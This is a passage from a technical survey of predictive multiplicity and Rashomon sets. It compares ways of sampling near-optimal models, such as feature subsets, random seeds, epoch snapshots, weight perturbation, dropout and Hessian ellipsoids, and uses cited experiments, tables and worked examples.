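| Data set | Sampled trees that passed | AUC, Rashomon Ensemble | AUC, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursery applications | 83.2% | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Heart disease | 50.3% | 0.839 | 0.834 |
| Breast cancer | 21.5% | 0.974 | 0.975 |
| Gamma rays (MAGIC) | 19.4% | 0.848 | 0.897 |
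| Diabetes readmission | 17.4% | 0.618 | 0.619 |
| Truck failures | 12.4% | 0.911 | 0.888 |
| Wine quality | 8.9% | 0.805 | 0.804 |
| MADELON (artificial) | under 0.5% | 0.746 | 0.852 |
| Speed dating | under 0.5% | 0.632 | 0.801 |

They report significant gains where the share of passing trees is large but not excessive. However, the ensemble clearly beats the strongest competitor only on truck failures, and the gap is 0.005 or less on five other data sets. On each of the two data sets at the bottom, fewer than 500 of the 100,000 trees passed. MADELON's cases form 32 clusters at the corners of a five-dimensional cube, and each cluster has a random label. A tree that lacks one of the dimensions mixes up clusters with different labels, unless another feature carries the same information.

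The share that passes also depends heavily on the threshold. When Zuin and Veloso predicted Brazil's electricity consumption, 82 percent of the sampled models had an average error of at most 7 percent, but only 4 percent had one of at most 5 percent. For diagnosing COVID-19 from blood counts, they required each tree to reach an AUC of 0.81, the level of an earlier published model, and 48 percent passed. The finished ensemble reached 0.917, so many of the trees that passed may be well short of the best achievable model, even though they match the published one.

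### Different columns, similar information

A model cannot use a feature it never receives, whereas retraining on the same inputs may or may not change which features it relies on. *Rashomon in the Streets* (Spieker, Betten and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments by Müller and colleagues in which models trained from different starting points gave the same outputs but had clearly different explanations. Spieker and colleagues themselves trained 100 gradient boosting models, each a sum of many small trees, on random selections of features and cases to predict a car's actions from the traffic around it. All 100 models performed within about 2 percent of one another, but SHAP ranked their features differently. The study cannot show how much the random feature selection contributed to this, because the cases and random seeds varied too.

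Removing a feature also doesn't remove all the information in it. A bank that drops last year's income but keeps income from the year before still has most of the same information. The more closely two features correlate, the more likely a model is to stay within the tolerance when one replaces the other, and the fewer people's predictions change. For the same reason, a model without access to an applicant's sex can still use proxies for it.

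Swapping one feature for another may matter more once conditions change. Zuin and Veloso trained an ensemble of models to predict deaths among COVID-19 patients at one Brazilian hospital, then applied them to patients from another. The models had performed similarly at the first hospital, but their performance varied unpredictably at the second. If two features are correlated at one hospital but not at another, models that substitute one for the other will make different predictions there.

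If a thorough search finds no near-optimal model without a certain feature, every near-optimal model in the class probably uses it. If the search does find one, the lowest possible reliance on that feature is zero, which gives an analyst the lower end of the range over which reliance can vary.

### Ties between scores

Simple risk scores give many people the same score, which is a problem when places are limited. Five yes-or-no features have at most 32 combinations, so a model that uses them can give at most 32 different scores, however precise its coefficients are. Whole-number points give some of these combinations the same total. The mammogram score with two age features has 16 possible totals for 961 patients. One FasterRisk model for COMPAS uses three features and has four totals for 6,907 people, an average of more than 1,700 people per total.

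Top-k selection then needs a rule for breaking ties. If 600 people share the highest total and a programme has 500 places, the score can't determine who gets one. Drawing lots produces a new allocation each time, even with the same model and features, so a researcher who attributes these differences to the choice of features will overstate its effect. Breaking ties by position in the data file avoids this, but it favours the same people every time and can make the allocations look more consistent than the scores justify. Different scores can also select the same people. In the healthcare comparison, 1,674 feature-based models gave only 502 unique allocations.

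### One Rashomon set or several

Models that use different features can belong to one Rashomon set, even though the definition requires a single model class H, because a model without a feature is a special case of a model with it. For example, a linear model of age and income is also a linear model of age, income and education in which education has a weight of zero. Similarly, a tree without a feature is a tree over all the features that never splits on that one, and a neural network without a feature is a network over all the features with zero weights on every connection from that one. If H(S) is the class of models that use only the features in S, then H(S) ⊆ H.

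They do so only if they all meet the same cut-off. Suppose the best model with all features has a loss of 0.300, the best model without income has a loss of 0.325, and the tolerance is 0.01. A model without income that has a loss of 0.330 is near-optimal among models without income, but it is outside the full set, whose cut-off is 0.310. A sampler that compares the models in each feature subset with that subset's own best model therefore collects models from several Rashomon sets. FasterRisk avoids this by comparing every swap with the same starting model, and Jain and colleagues avoid it by using one reference for all their feature-based models.

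Adding features can also change the Rashomon set. When a data set has few features, Ho suggests adding their products and sums. This enlarges H and may lower the best achievable loss, in which case some models that qualified before no longer do.

Other samplers may never find restricted models, even when those models belong to the full Rashomon set. Ordinary training hardly ever sets all of a network's weights on a feature to exactly zero. Thousands of training runs with all the features could fail to produce a network that ignores income, even if one exists within the tolerance. Removing income from the training data produces a network that ignores it in a single run.

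## Shuffling the data order and changing other random seeds

Training the same neural network twice on the same data usually gives two different models, because the training procedure makes random choices, such as the order of the data. A researcher can therefore repeat the training and keep the near-optimal models. A random seed, the number that starts a random number generator, controls each kind of choice, so the researcher can also vary one kind and hold the others fixed.

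### How chance enters training

Training starts from random weights, the random initialisation. The computer then shuffles the training cases and splits them into mini-batches of, say, 128 cases. For each mini-batch, it computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss on those cases rises fastest, and moves the weights a small step the opposite way:

new weights = old weights − η · gradient

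Here η is the learning rate. An epoch is one pass through all the mini-batches. The computer usually reshuffles the cases before each epoch, and training may take hundreds of epochs.

The order matters because each step starts where the previous one ended. Suppose a model has a single weight w, which is also its prediction, and is trained on two cases with true values of 1 and 0. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is w minus the true value. Let w start at 0.5 and η be 0.1. If the 1 comes first, w moves to 0.55 and then to 0.495. If the 0 comes first, w moves to 0.45 and then to 0.505. The final weight is closer to the true value that came last. With η at 0.5, the gap between the two results grows from 0.01 to 0.25.

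Many networks also use dropout, which switches off a random share of the units at every training step to discourage memorising. The list of units switched off is called the dropout mask. (Inference-time dropout is a different technique, which makes new models from a trained one.) Initialisation introduces randomness once, at the start, while the data order and the dropout masks introduce it throughout training.

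### Independent runs and successive epochs

Researchers use "shuffling" for two procedures. Apicella and colleagues train a network from start to finish many times, each time with a different data order. Jain and colleagues train a network once, save its predictions after each epoch, and treat each set of predictions as the output of a separate model.

Treating the network at each epoch as a separate model takes far less training. Getting 200 models from independent runs of 300 epochs each takes 60,000 epochs. A single run of 300 epochs also yields 200 models, even after discarding the first 100 epochs, when the network may still be improving.

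Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) proposed this shortcut in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*. They wanted to know why the fairness of a network varies so much between training runs. Their main measure, average odds, is the average of the gap between two groups in true positive rates and the gap in false positive rates. In their main experiment, a network with one hidden layer of 64 units used US census data to predict whether people had high incomes.

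In one study, researchers trained 50 networks in each of three conditions. Changing only the data order made average odds, a fairness metric, vary about as much as changing both the order and the initial weights. Changing only the initial weights made it vary much less. From epoch 100 to epoch 300, average odds rose and fell together in runs with the same data order but different initial weights, with an average correlation of 0.94. For runs with the same initial weights but different data orders, the correlation was 0.04. Two other prediction tasks gave similar results.

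As in the example with one weight, the most recent training cases seem to matter most. Ganesh and colleagues took 1,000 checkpoints (saved copies of a network) from different runs and epochs and trained them further on the same sequence of mini-batches. The longer this sequence was, the closer the checkpoints' fairness scores became, whatever their earlier training. If the data order in the last epoch largely determines fairness, one more epoch with a new order should change the score about as much as a whole new run.

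To check this, they compared the final scores of many runs with the scores from epochs 100 to 300 of a single run. The two cumulative distributions differed by at most 0.07. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples could come from the same distribution, gave a p-value of 0.712. They interpret this as the probability that the distributions are the same, but it means that identical distributions would produce a gap at least this large in about 71 percent of tests. The test also assumes independent draws, and successive epochs are not independent. The best model among 50 epochs of one run was about as fair as the best among 50 separate runs, and finding it took a fiftieth of the computation.

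### From group fairness to individual outcomes

Two models with the same average odds can make mistakes about different people. Suppose two models each wrongly refuse ten out of 100 qualified women and ten out of 100 qualified men. The gap in true positive rates is zero for both, but between them they may have refused 40 different people. A correlation of 0.94 between fairness scores therefore does not show whether networks with different initial weights treat the same individuals alike.

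Jain and colleagues nevertheless cite Ganesh and colleagues for the claim that epochs approximate the variation in predictions from different initial weights. Ganesh and colleagues did not test that claim. Within a run, they counted the people whose prediction changed at least once after epoch 100. The share among women with high incomes, the smallest group in the data, was almost twice that in any other group. Comparing epochs can therefore reveal some unstable predictions, but they did not check whether predictions for the same people also differ between runs.

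Epochs of one run have a shared history, which can hide disagreement. Suppose that half of all runs approve an applicant in every late epoch, and the other half refuse her in every late epoch. Her pairwise consistency is about 0.5 across independent runs but 1 within any single run. In less extreme cases, let ρ be the correlation between her outcomes in two epochs of the same run, measured over many repeated runs. Then m epochs estimate her approval rate only as precisely as a smaller number of independent models:

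effective number of models = m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 200 epochs and a correlation of just 0.1, the effective number is below ten.

Experiments on how training paths diverge give a reason to expect such correlations. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a partly trained network, slightly changed the weights of one copy, and continued training both with identical random choices. They measured the loss along the straight line between the two final sets of weights. If it rises, the networks are in different valleys of the loss. Changing a single weight early in training reliably led to different valleys, but the same change later did not. They also review earlier experiments that found a similar pattern when the two copies were given different data orders. Late epochs of one run therefore probably stay in one valley, while independent runs reach several. This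 evidence is indirect, because models in the same valley can still make different predictions.

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, saved five models from one run of 500 epochs, raising the learning rate after each to move the network away from its previous position. Averaging the five models' predictions reduced variation between runs about as much as averaging two to four independently trained networks, depending on the measure. This gives a rough estimate of how much variety is lost by taking models from one run instead of training them independently. Ordinary successive epochs are much closer together in training and probably add less. In one setting of the healthcare comparison, 959 epochs gave only 75 unique allocations, as one would expect if many of the models were near-copies.

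### Varying one source of chance at a time

Apicella and colleagues used independent runs to find out which random choices matter most. They trained 80 pools of 100 networks, one for each combination of five data sets, four batch sizes and four conditions. Three of the conditions each changed one random choice (the initial weights, the data order or the dropout masks). The fourth changed all three, as ordinary training does.

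Three of the data sets are tables: acoustic measurements of spoken letters (ISOLET), handwritten digits reduced to 64 numbers, and simulated waveforms. The network for these has two hidden layers of 256 units. The network for the two image collections, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object), is ResNet-20, which has 20 layers and was designed for images. The loss was the error rate on the test set. The table gives the standard deviation of test accuracy, in percentage points, for a batch size of 64.

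| Data set | Initial weights | Data order | Dropout masks | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISOLET | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Digits | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Waveforms | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

A wide spread in accuracy leads to a small empirical Rashomon set, because the best network in the pool sets the cut-off. If accuracies follow a bell curve, the best of 100 networks lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. With a tolerance of 0.01, about three of 100 ISOLET networks with different initial weights would qualify, compared with five or six of 100 with different data orders. In the experiments on tabular data, changing the initial weights mostly gave the smallest sets. Changing the data order usually gave the largest, followed by changing the dropout masks.

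Although the sets from different initial weights were small, they had the highest ambiguity. Adding models to a set cannot lower its ambiguity, so the difference would probably be larger between sets of equal size. The pools that varied all three sources were similar in size and ambiguity to those that varied only the initial weights.

Every pool with fixed initial weights used the same seed, so the results for data order and dropout on a given data set depend on only one starting point. On the waveform data, these pools had average accuracies of 83.2 to 83.9 percent, whereas the pools with varied initial weights averaged 84.0 to 84.5 percent, so that starting point may have been slightly worse than most. Repeating the experiment from several fixed starting points would show whether the smaller spread and lower ambiguity are typical.

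The sources differed less on the image data. Nearly all the Fashion-MNIST networks qualified even at small tolerances, and ambiguity typically stayed below 20 percent. On CIFAR-10, ambiguity reached about 50 percent. One would expect two networks with about 86 percent accuracy to disagree on only about 14 percent of cases, but ambiguity is far higher because it is a worst-case measure. Disagreement was spread more widely on the image data than on several other data sets, where a small group of cases accounted for most of it.

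Apicella and colleagues also used four attribution methods to compare the features behind shared predictions. On tabular data, features overlapped least between networks with different initial weights, and more between networks that differed only in data order or dropout masks. The gap was again smaller on images. One suggested explanation is that chance overlap is more likely on CIFAR-10, where the top 10 percent is 307 features, but the average chance overlap doesn't depend on the number of features.

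The experiments cannot separate the effect of the data from that of the network, because each type of network was trained on only one type of data. The learning rate also differed, at 0.001 for the tabular data and 0.1 for the images.

### When one changed bit is enough

Summers and Dinneen had earlier found hardly any difference between sources of randomness. They trained a 14-layer image network on CIFAR-10, with 100 runs for each row of this table.

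| What differed between runs | Average pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|
| Initial weights | 10.7% |
| Data order | 10.6% |
| Random cropping and flipping of images | 10.7% |
| Variation in low-level computations | 10.5% |
| All of the above | 10.7% |
| The last bit of one initial weight | 10.6% |

Changing a single bit might turn a weight of −0.0066514308 into −0.0066514313. In one pair of runs that differed only by such a change, accuracy differed by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. The gap had almost closed by the end of training, but the networks had become different models. Since training can amplify even the smallest difference in weights, any source of chance that affects the weights should produce at least this much disagreement. Pairs of runs of a small language model likewise disagreed on about as many predictions after a one-bit change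 (17.7 percent) as with different initial weights (17.3 percent).

Other models amplified small differences much less. In linear models, changing one bit did not alter a single prediction, because the loss has only one minimum and every run moves toward it. Linear models with different initial weights disagreed on 0.5 percent of images, compared with 5.5 percent when all sources of randomness varied, so chance during training mattered more than the starting weights. On MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits, a one-bit change produced 0.30 percent disagreement, about half of the 0.56 percent from all sources together.

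### Why the findings differ

The two studies broadly agree about images, where Apicella and colleagues also found only small differences between the sources. They disagree about whether this holds for small networks trained on tabular data.

One possible explanation is the length of training. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 with thousands of runs. After four epochs, changing only the initial weights gave a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.38 percentage points, compared with 0.45 for all sources of randomness. After 64 epochs, the figures were 0.158 and 0.160. Short runs leave less time for small differences to grow. But the tabular networks trained for 100 epochs, and their accuracy on ISOLET was about the same with batches of 32 as with batches of 256, despite taking eight times as many steps with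 the smaller batches. So it seems unlikely that these networks simply needed more training.

The learning rate is a more plausible explanation. Jordan cites an earlier experiment in which data order affected predictions less than initialisation did when the learning rate was below its best value. Kwok and colleagues cite evidence that lower learning rates make training less sensitive to data order, and they found that wider and shallower networks are more stable. When training is stable, networks with the same initial weights stay close together, while those with different initial weights may remain apart. This would produce the pattern on the tabular data, where the networks were shallow and the learning rate was low. Summers and Dinneen varied the learning rate only between 0.1 and 0.4, and within that range neither data order nor initialisation had a clearly larger effect.

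Making a network shallow isn't enough to guarantee stability. When Summers and Dinneen trained networks with one fully connected hidden layer on CIFAR-10, a one-bit change led to disagreement on 23.4 percent of images, close to the 24.9 percent from all sources of randomness combined. Training the same small network on the same tabular data at several learning rates would be a direct test.

Ganesh and colleagues also used a small network with a learning rate of 0.001, yet found that data order dominated. This may be partly because they trained their networks for about 321,000 steps, while Apicella and colleagues trained their tabular networks for fewer than 20,000. They also measured error rates for groups rather than predictions for individuals, and a group's error rates can follow the latest mini-batches while individual predictions still depend on the initial weights.

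Studies of other networks have produced several different rankings:

- In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), changing only the initial weights of a language model reproduced 93 percent of the standard deviation in its loss, and changing only the data order reproduced 88 percent. There were just five models in each condition, so the difference between the two means little.
- *The FID Lottery* (2026) measured how much the quality of an image generator varied. Initial weights alone gave 67 percent of the full standard deviation, data order 51 percent, and the random noise that this type of training adds at every step 77 percent. If the three sources contributed independently, their variances would add up to the total, but they add up to about 129 percent of it. The sources overlap, as one would expect if training amplifies whatever difference comes first.
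- *Uncertain but Useful* (2025) found that initialisation dominated on MNIST, where some initial weights reduced accuracy from about 99 percent to 94 percent. A network that much worse would fall outside most Rashomon sets.
- *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes the effect of data order as surprisingly important, and *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found signs that it matters slightly more than initialisation.
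- In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), the two sources had similar effects on accuracy for data unlike the training data, and neither affected accuracy on familiar data.

Most of these studies measured the spread of an overall score, which can be small even when models disagree about many individuals. The ranking of seeds matters little for getting a varied sample from independent runs, because changing every seed takes no more compute than changing one. But it matters a lot when the sample comes from the epochs of a single run, because all of those models have the same initial weights.

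### Medical images and a random last layer

*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* changed only a small part of the initialisation. The researchers took networks already trained to classify ordinary photographs, replaced the last layer with random weights, and trained the whole network on medical images. They trained 50 networks for each combination of five data sets and four network designs, 1,000 in total, and kept everything else the same, including the data order.

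Even this limited change led to conflicting diagnoses. At least one of the 50 networks disagreed with the others on 1.2 percent of blood cell images for one design, and on 50 percent of breast ultrasound images for another. The ultrasound networks were trained on only 546 images, compared with nearly 12,000 for the blood cell networks.

The two figures also reflect very different tolerances. The researchers drew a confidence interval around the best network's error rate and accepted any network whose own interval overlapped it. For the ultrasound networks, tested on only 156 images, the best error rate was 7.1 percent and the cut-off was 17.9 percent. For the blood cell networks, the best error rate was 0.6 percent and the cut-off was 1.3 percent. With a tolerance of one percentage point, fewer ultrasound networks would qualify, and ambiguity would probably be lower.

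However, a narrow tolerance can exclude networks that were merely unlucky on the test set. When Jordan split the CIFAR-10 test images into two halves, the quarter of networks that did best on one half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other. In the medical study, too, accuracy on the validation set poorly predicted accuracy on the test set.

Two networks can differ even when their intervals overlap, because the intervals compare only overall error rates. The researchers also used McNemar's test, which is based on the cases that only one of the two networks gets right. By this test, only 12 percent of the alternatives for one network design on abdominal CT scans were indistinguishable from the best network on the test set. Using it to define the Rashomon set would keep far fewer of the same 50 networks.

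The amount of disagreement also depended on network size. On the ultrasound images, networks with 19.5 million parameters had an average accuracy of 89.1 percent, compared with 84.7 percent for those with 5.3 million. The share of images on which all 50 networks agreed was also 12.8 percentage points higher for the larger size. On chest X-rays, the larger networks were no more accurate, and that share hardly differed.

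## Perturbing the weights of a trained model

Retraining takes a full run, or at least another epoch, for every new model. A researcher who already has a good model can instead change its weights directly and check whether the loss stays within the tolerance. This is much faster, but it only finds models near the original.

### How far the weights can move

For ridge regression, a formula gives the exact answer. Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. It chooses the weights w that minimise

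L(w) = Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ wⱼ²

where yᵢ is the true value for person i and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This loss is quadratic, so it forms a perfect bowl around the best weights w*. Semenova and colleagues showed that the Rashomon set is an ellipsoid centred on w*:

R(ε) = { w : (w − w*)ᵀ (XᵀX + λI) (w − w*) ≤ ε }

Here X is the data table, with one row per person, and I is the identity matrix. When the model has two weights, the set is a filled ellipse.

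Suppose a bank has data on 100 applicants and uses their incomes from last year and the year before, both rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. The two incomes have a correlation of 0.99, and λ is 1. If one changes the weights by d₁ and d₂, the loss rises by

101·d₁² + 198·d₁·d₂ + 101·d₂²

Let the best weights be 0.5 and 0.5, with a loss of 100, and let the tolerance be 2.

| Weight, last year | Weight, year before | Rise in loss | In the Rashomon set |
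|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | yes |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| 1.20 | −0.20 | 1.96 | yes |
| 0.57 | 0.57 | 1.96 | yes |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 4.00 | no |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 25.25 | no |

The ellipse extends 1.0 from the centre in the direction that raises one weight and lowers the other, but only 0.1 in the direction that raises both. Nearly everyone here has similar incomes in both years, so trading one weight against the other barely changes their predictions, whereas raising both weights changes almost every prediction.

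Changing the weights mostly affects the scores of the few people whose incomes differed between the two years. For an applicant whose income was one standard deviation above average last year and average the year before, the best model gives a score of 0.5 and the third model in the table gives 1.2. Swapping the third model's two weights changes her score to −0.2.

### Pushing one person's score to the limit

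No such formula exists for a whole neural network, so Hsu and Calmon search for the extremes. Their adversarial weight perturbation works as follows:

1. Start from a trained network and choose a person and a class.
2. Compute how each weight affects that person's score for the class, and move all the weights a small step in the direction that raises the score.
3. Recompute the loss on the whole data set. Repeat the previous step until the loss passes the cut-off or the score exceeds 0.9.
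4. Save the person's scores, restore the original weights, and go on to the next class or person.

The algorithm printed in Hsu and Calmon's paper saves the scores after the step that crosses the cut-off, so the saved model is slightly outside the Rashomon set. Undoing that step before saving the scores would fix this.

The loss rises because changing the weights to raise one person's score also changes other people's scores. If that person is in the data set, her own loss counts too. When her score for the true class falls from 0.9 to 0.1, her cross-entropy rises by 2.2. Averaged over 200 people, that adds 0.011 to the loss, which exceeds a tolerance of 0.01 even if no one else's prediction changes. Averaged over 10,000 people, it adds only 0.0002, so the same tolerance permits much larger changes for individuals in large data sets.

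Hsu and Calmon also tried two alternatives, and neither found much multiplicity. When they flipped a person's label and retrained, the new networks mostly failed to fit the false label, since one case hardly affects the average loss. They also tried moving every weight by the same tiny amount, using only the sign of the gradient to choose the direction. Even with a step of 0.0001, most of the resulting networks fell outside the Rashomon set. As with the ridge ellipse, this may be because a step that ignores the shape of the loss will usually include some movement in a direction where the set is narrow.

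### How many runs and how many models

Adversarial weight perturbation takes n × c runs for n people and c classes. One census test set has 7,541 people and two income classes, so it needs 15,082 runs. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* omits the method on this data set because it would take too long. On a credit data set with 164 test cases, the method averaged about ten seconds per model, so the 328 runs would take almost an hour. Hsu and Calmon made the census data manageable by testing on only 5 percent of it, or about 2,300 people.

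The search runs once per class because at most c models are needed to reach a person's full Rashomon Capacity, where c is the number of classes. At the weighting that maximises capacity, every model with any weight is equally far from the central list of probabilities, q, and q is the weighted average of those models' scores. The c probabilities must add up to 1, so only c − 1 of them can vary freely. By Carathéodory's theorem, a weighted average of any number of points in c − 1 dimensions is also a weighted average of at most c of those points. Keeping at most c of the models and reweighting them so that their average is still q therefore gives the same capacity.

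With two classes, the method looks for exactly the two scores that determine capacity. With three or more, the c models that determine capacity may not be the ones with the highest score for each class. In an invented example, three models give a person the probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0.5, 0.5), and three others each give 0.52 to a different class and 0.24 to each of the remaining two. All six together have a capacity of 1.50. The second three have the highest score for each class, but their capacity is only 1.08, so even a perfect search for the highest scores would miss most of the spread.

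In Hsu and Calmon's experiments, the method nevertheless found higher capacities than training 100 networks from different random weights did. But on data about US high school students, the retrained networks had an average accuracy of 62.5 percent and the networks chosen for perturbation had 70.4 percent, so the two samples came from different Rashomon sets and their capacities are not entirely comparable.

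### Random changes instead of targeted ones

Inference-time dropout needs no search. It multiplies the weights of a trained network by random factors and keeps the result if the loss is within the tolerance. The Bernoulli version sets each factor to 0 with probability p and to 1 otherwise, so it removes some units entirely. The Gaussian version draws each factor from a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance α, so it only rescales the units. Each set of factors stays the same for all people, so it defines one new model.

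For ridge regression with Bernoulli dropout, *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* derives the average rise in squared error:

expected rise = p(1 − p) Σⱼ wⱼ² Σᵢ xᵢⱼ²

In the income example, with p = 0.1, the formula gives 0.09 × 50 = 4.5. This is the rise in loss from the average of all draws, which is the original model with its weights shrunk from 0.50 to 0.45. Shrinking the weights adds about 1.1, so the average rise over the original model is 5.6, nearly three times the tolerance. Yet 81 percent of the draws pass, because they remove neither weight and are therefore copies of the original model. All other draws raise the loss by at least 25.

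Gaussian dropout does better here. With α = 0.04, each weight varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, and about 68 percent of draws pass. The accepted models differ from one another, but they form a round cloud inside the long, thin ellipse of the Rashomon set. The ellipse's width limits how large α can be, so about 95 percent of the accepted models lie in the middle fifth of its length. For an applicant one standard deviation above average last year and one below the year before, the full Rashomon set allows scores from −1.41 to 1.41, but the scores from dropout have a standard deviation of only 0.14. Dropout also leaves a weight of zero at zero, so in a linear model it never produces a model that uses a feature the original ignores.

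For a neural network with K layers of weights, the researchers prove that with probability at least 1 − ρ, Gaussian dropout raises the loss by no more than

(1/ρ) · M^K · S · ((mα + 1)^K − 1)

where m is the size of the widest layer, M limits the sum of squared weights in each layer, and S is the average squared length of the inputs. The bound applies to squared-error losses. It guarantees that small enough noise is safe, but it is too loose to help anyone choose α. With two layers of weights, 1,000 units and α = 0.1, the last factor is already 10,200. In the experiments, networks of this size tolerated an α of up to 0.6 with changes in accuracy of about one percentage point. A user still has to compute the loss of every candidate.

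Computing a loss is fast, however. The table gives average seconds per model, without the time for training the original network.

| Data set | Retraining | Adversarial weight perturbation | Gaussian dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income (census) | 19.35 | not run | 0.063 |
| Credit Approval | 0.51 | 10.18 | 0.0019 |
| Dermatology | 0.11 | 4.27 | 0.0038 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 3,985 | not run | 1.32 |

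The reported speedup of 20 to 5,000 times combines two comparisons. Gaussian dropout was about 29 to 306 times as fast as retraining on the six tabular data sets, and about 1,100 to 5,300 times as fast as adversarial weight perturbation on the four where the researchers ran both. Dropout was also fast enough to make an experiment feasible on a large network that draws boxes around people in photographs. Versions of that network with nearly the same precision made conflicting predictions on 30 to 50 percent of the samples.

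### What a high acceptance rate means

On most of the data sets, Gaussian dropout also produced usable models more reliably than retraining did. This table shows the percentage of candidates within the tolerance.

| Data set | ε | Retraining | Bernoulli dropout | Gaussian dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.001 | 29.5 | 0.0 | 75.0 |
| Adult Income | 0.004 | 81.3 | 75.0 | 87.4 |
| Credit Approval | 0.001 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 63.0 |
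| Contraception | 0.007 | 92.0 | 0.0 | 66.0 |
| Contraception | 0.011 | 98.9 | 64.4 | 75.4 |

The figures for retraining are hard to interpret. To get networks with a range of losses, the researchers trained the new ones for fewer epochs than the original, 20 to 55 instead of 100 on Adult Income and one to nine on a bank marketing data set. Many of these networks may have failed only because their training was unfinished.

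The acceptance rates for dropout depend on how much noise the researchers chose. On Adult Income, the rates for Bernoulli dropout at the four tolerances tested are 0, 50, 66.67 and 75 percent, or 0/1, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. It looks as if all models with a given dropout rate passed or failed together, and the researchers included more dropout rates at higher tolerances. Using less noise can raise the acceptance rate, up to 100 percent with no noise.

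In a test on the credit data with p = 0.04, the average candidate raised the loss by 0.006. At the 80th percentile of people, the standard deviation of a person's scores was 0.045 across all candidates and 0.011 across those that raised the loss by at most 0.006. So the filter mostly kept the candidates that had changed the predictions least. An older use of dropout, which estimates how uncertain a network is, keeps every draw and would have given the larger figure.

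On the six tabular data sets, dropout mostly found more multiplicity than retraining at the same tolerance, even after filtering. Adversarial weight perturbation found the most where the researchers ran it. Differences in sample size may explain part of the gap between dropout and retraining. On the credit data, only 16 of 600 retrained networks met a tolerance of 0.004, whereas the researchers drew 100 dropout models at each of 21 noise levels. But retraining also produced multiplicity values near zero on the bank marketing data, where about 220 of 900 networks met that tolerance. These were wide networks with one hidden layer, trained at a low learning rate, and separate training runs may end up with similar predictions.

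### Using an ellipsoid for networks

Near a minimum, any smooth loss is approximately quadratic, so an ellipsoid can also approximate part of a neural network's Rashomon set. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, use

{ θ : ½ (θ − θ̂)ᵀ H (θ − θ̂) ≤ ε }

where θ̂ is the trained model's weights and H is the Hessian, a matrix that records how sharply the loss curves in each direction. For ridge regression, this is the exact ellipsoid again. Inverting H takes roughly p³ operations for p weights, or 10¹⁸ for a million weights. For neural networks, Turbal and colleagues therefore freeze every layer except the last and build the ellipsoid from that layer's weights.

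The lowest score that any model in the ellipsoid gives to a person x is then

θ̂·x − √(2ε · xᵀH⁻¹x)

Replacing the minus sign with a plus gives the highest score. These are scores before the network converts them to probabilities. In the income example, an applicant one standard deviation above average in both years gets a score between 0.86 and 1.14. One who was above average last year and below average the year before gets a score between −1.41 and 1.41. Adversarial weight perturbation would need two searches per applicant to find these extremes.

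Turbal and colleagues use the formula to advise people a model has refused. A bank might tell an applicant to reduce her debt by a certain amount, but that advice is little use if the bank's next, equally accurate model still refuses her. ElliCE searches for the smallest change that raises her lowest score above the approval threshold. Turbal and colleagues tested the advice on networks from three samplers, with a tolerance of 10 percent of the training loss. The table shows the share of recommendations that worked for every network in the sample.

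| Data set and method | Retrained | Dropout | Adversarial perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity credit, ElliCE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Home equity credit, T:Rex | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Diabetes, ElliCE | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Diabetes, ROAR | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.31 |

T:Rex and ROAR are earlier methods for giving robust advice. Most of their recommendations survived retraining, but few survived perturbation, so a researcher who tested them only on retrained networks would have thought them fairly safe. ElliCE achieved its results by recommending larger changes. On the credit data, the average size of its recommended changes was 3.53 in the test with retrained networks and 5.06 in the one with adversarial perturbation. The dropout and perturbation tests also suit ElliCE, because both samplers start from the same trained network as its ellipsoid.

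### Rescaling the inputs

The methods so far need access to a model's weights. Li, Barnard and Deng (2026) argue in *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability* that a sampler should accept any reference model and any loss function, an axiom they call generalizability. Their other axiom, implementation sparsity, requires the sampler to return a small set of valid models that differ in how they use the features.

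An earlier version of the work, *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets* (2024), explains how a sampler can do this by rescaling the inputs and leaving the reference model unchanged. Multiplying last year's income by 1.2 in a linear model has the same effect as raising the weight on income by 20 percent. In a neural network, it has the same effect as rescaling every first-layer weight on that input. The sampler works on one feature at a time, lets the loss rise towards the tolerance in stages, and records the models it reaches.

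Li and colleagues evaluate samplers with two measures. The search efficiency ratio is the share of the models tried that belong to the Rashomon set. The 2024 version of the sampler has a ratio of 1 by design, but so would a sampler that returned near-copies of the reference model. The functional explanation range avoids this problem by measuring how much feature importance varies across the sampled models. It is the difference between each feature's highest and lowest importance, summed over all features. In the 2026 experiments, on a synthetic task and five real data sets, Li and colleagues matched or exceeded the range from exhaustive methods with up to about 100 times fewer models. One of the exhaustive methods was TreeFARMS, which lists every near-optimal sparse decision tree.

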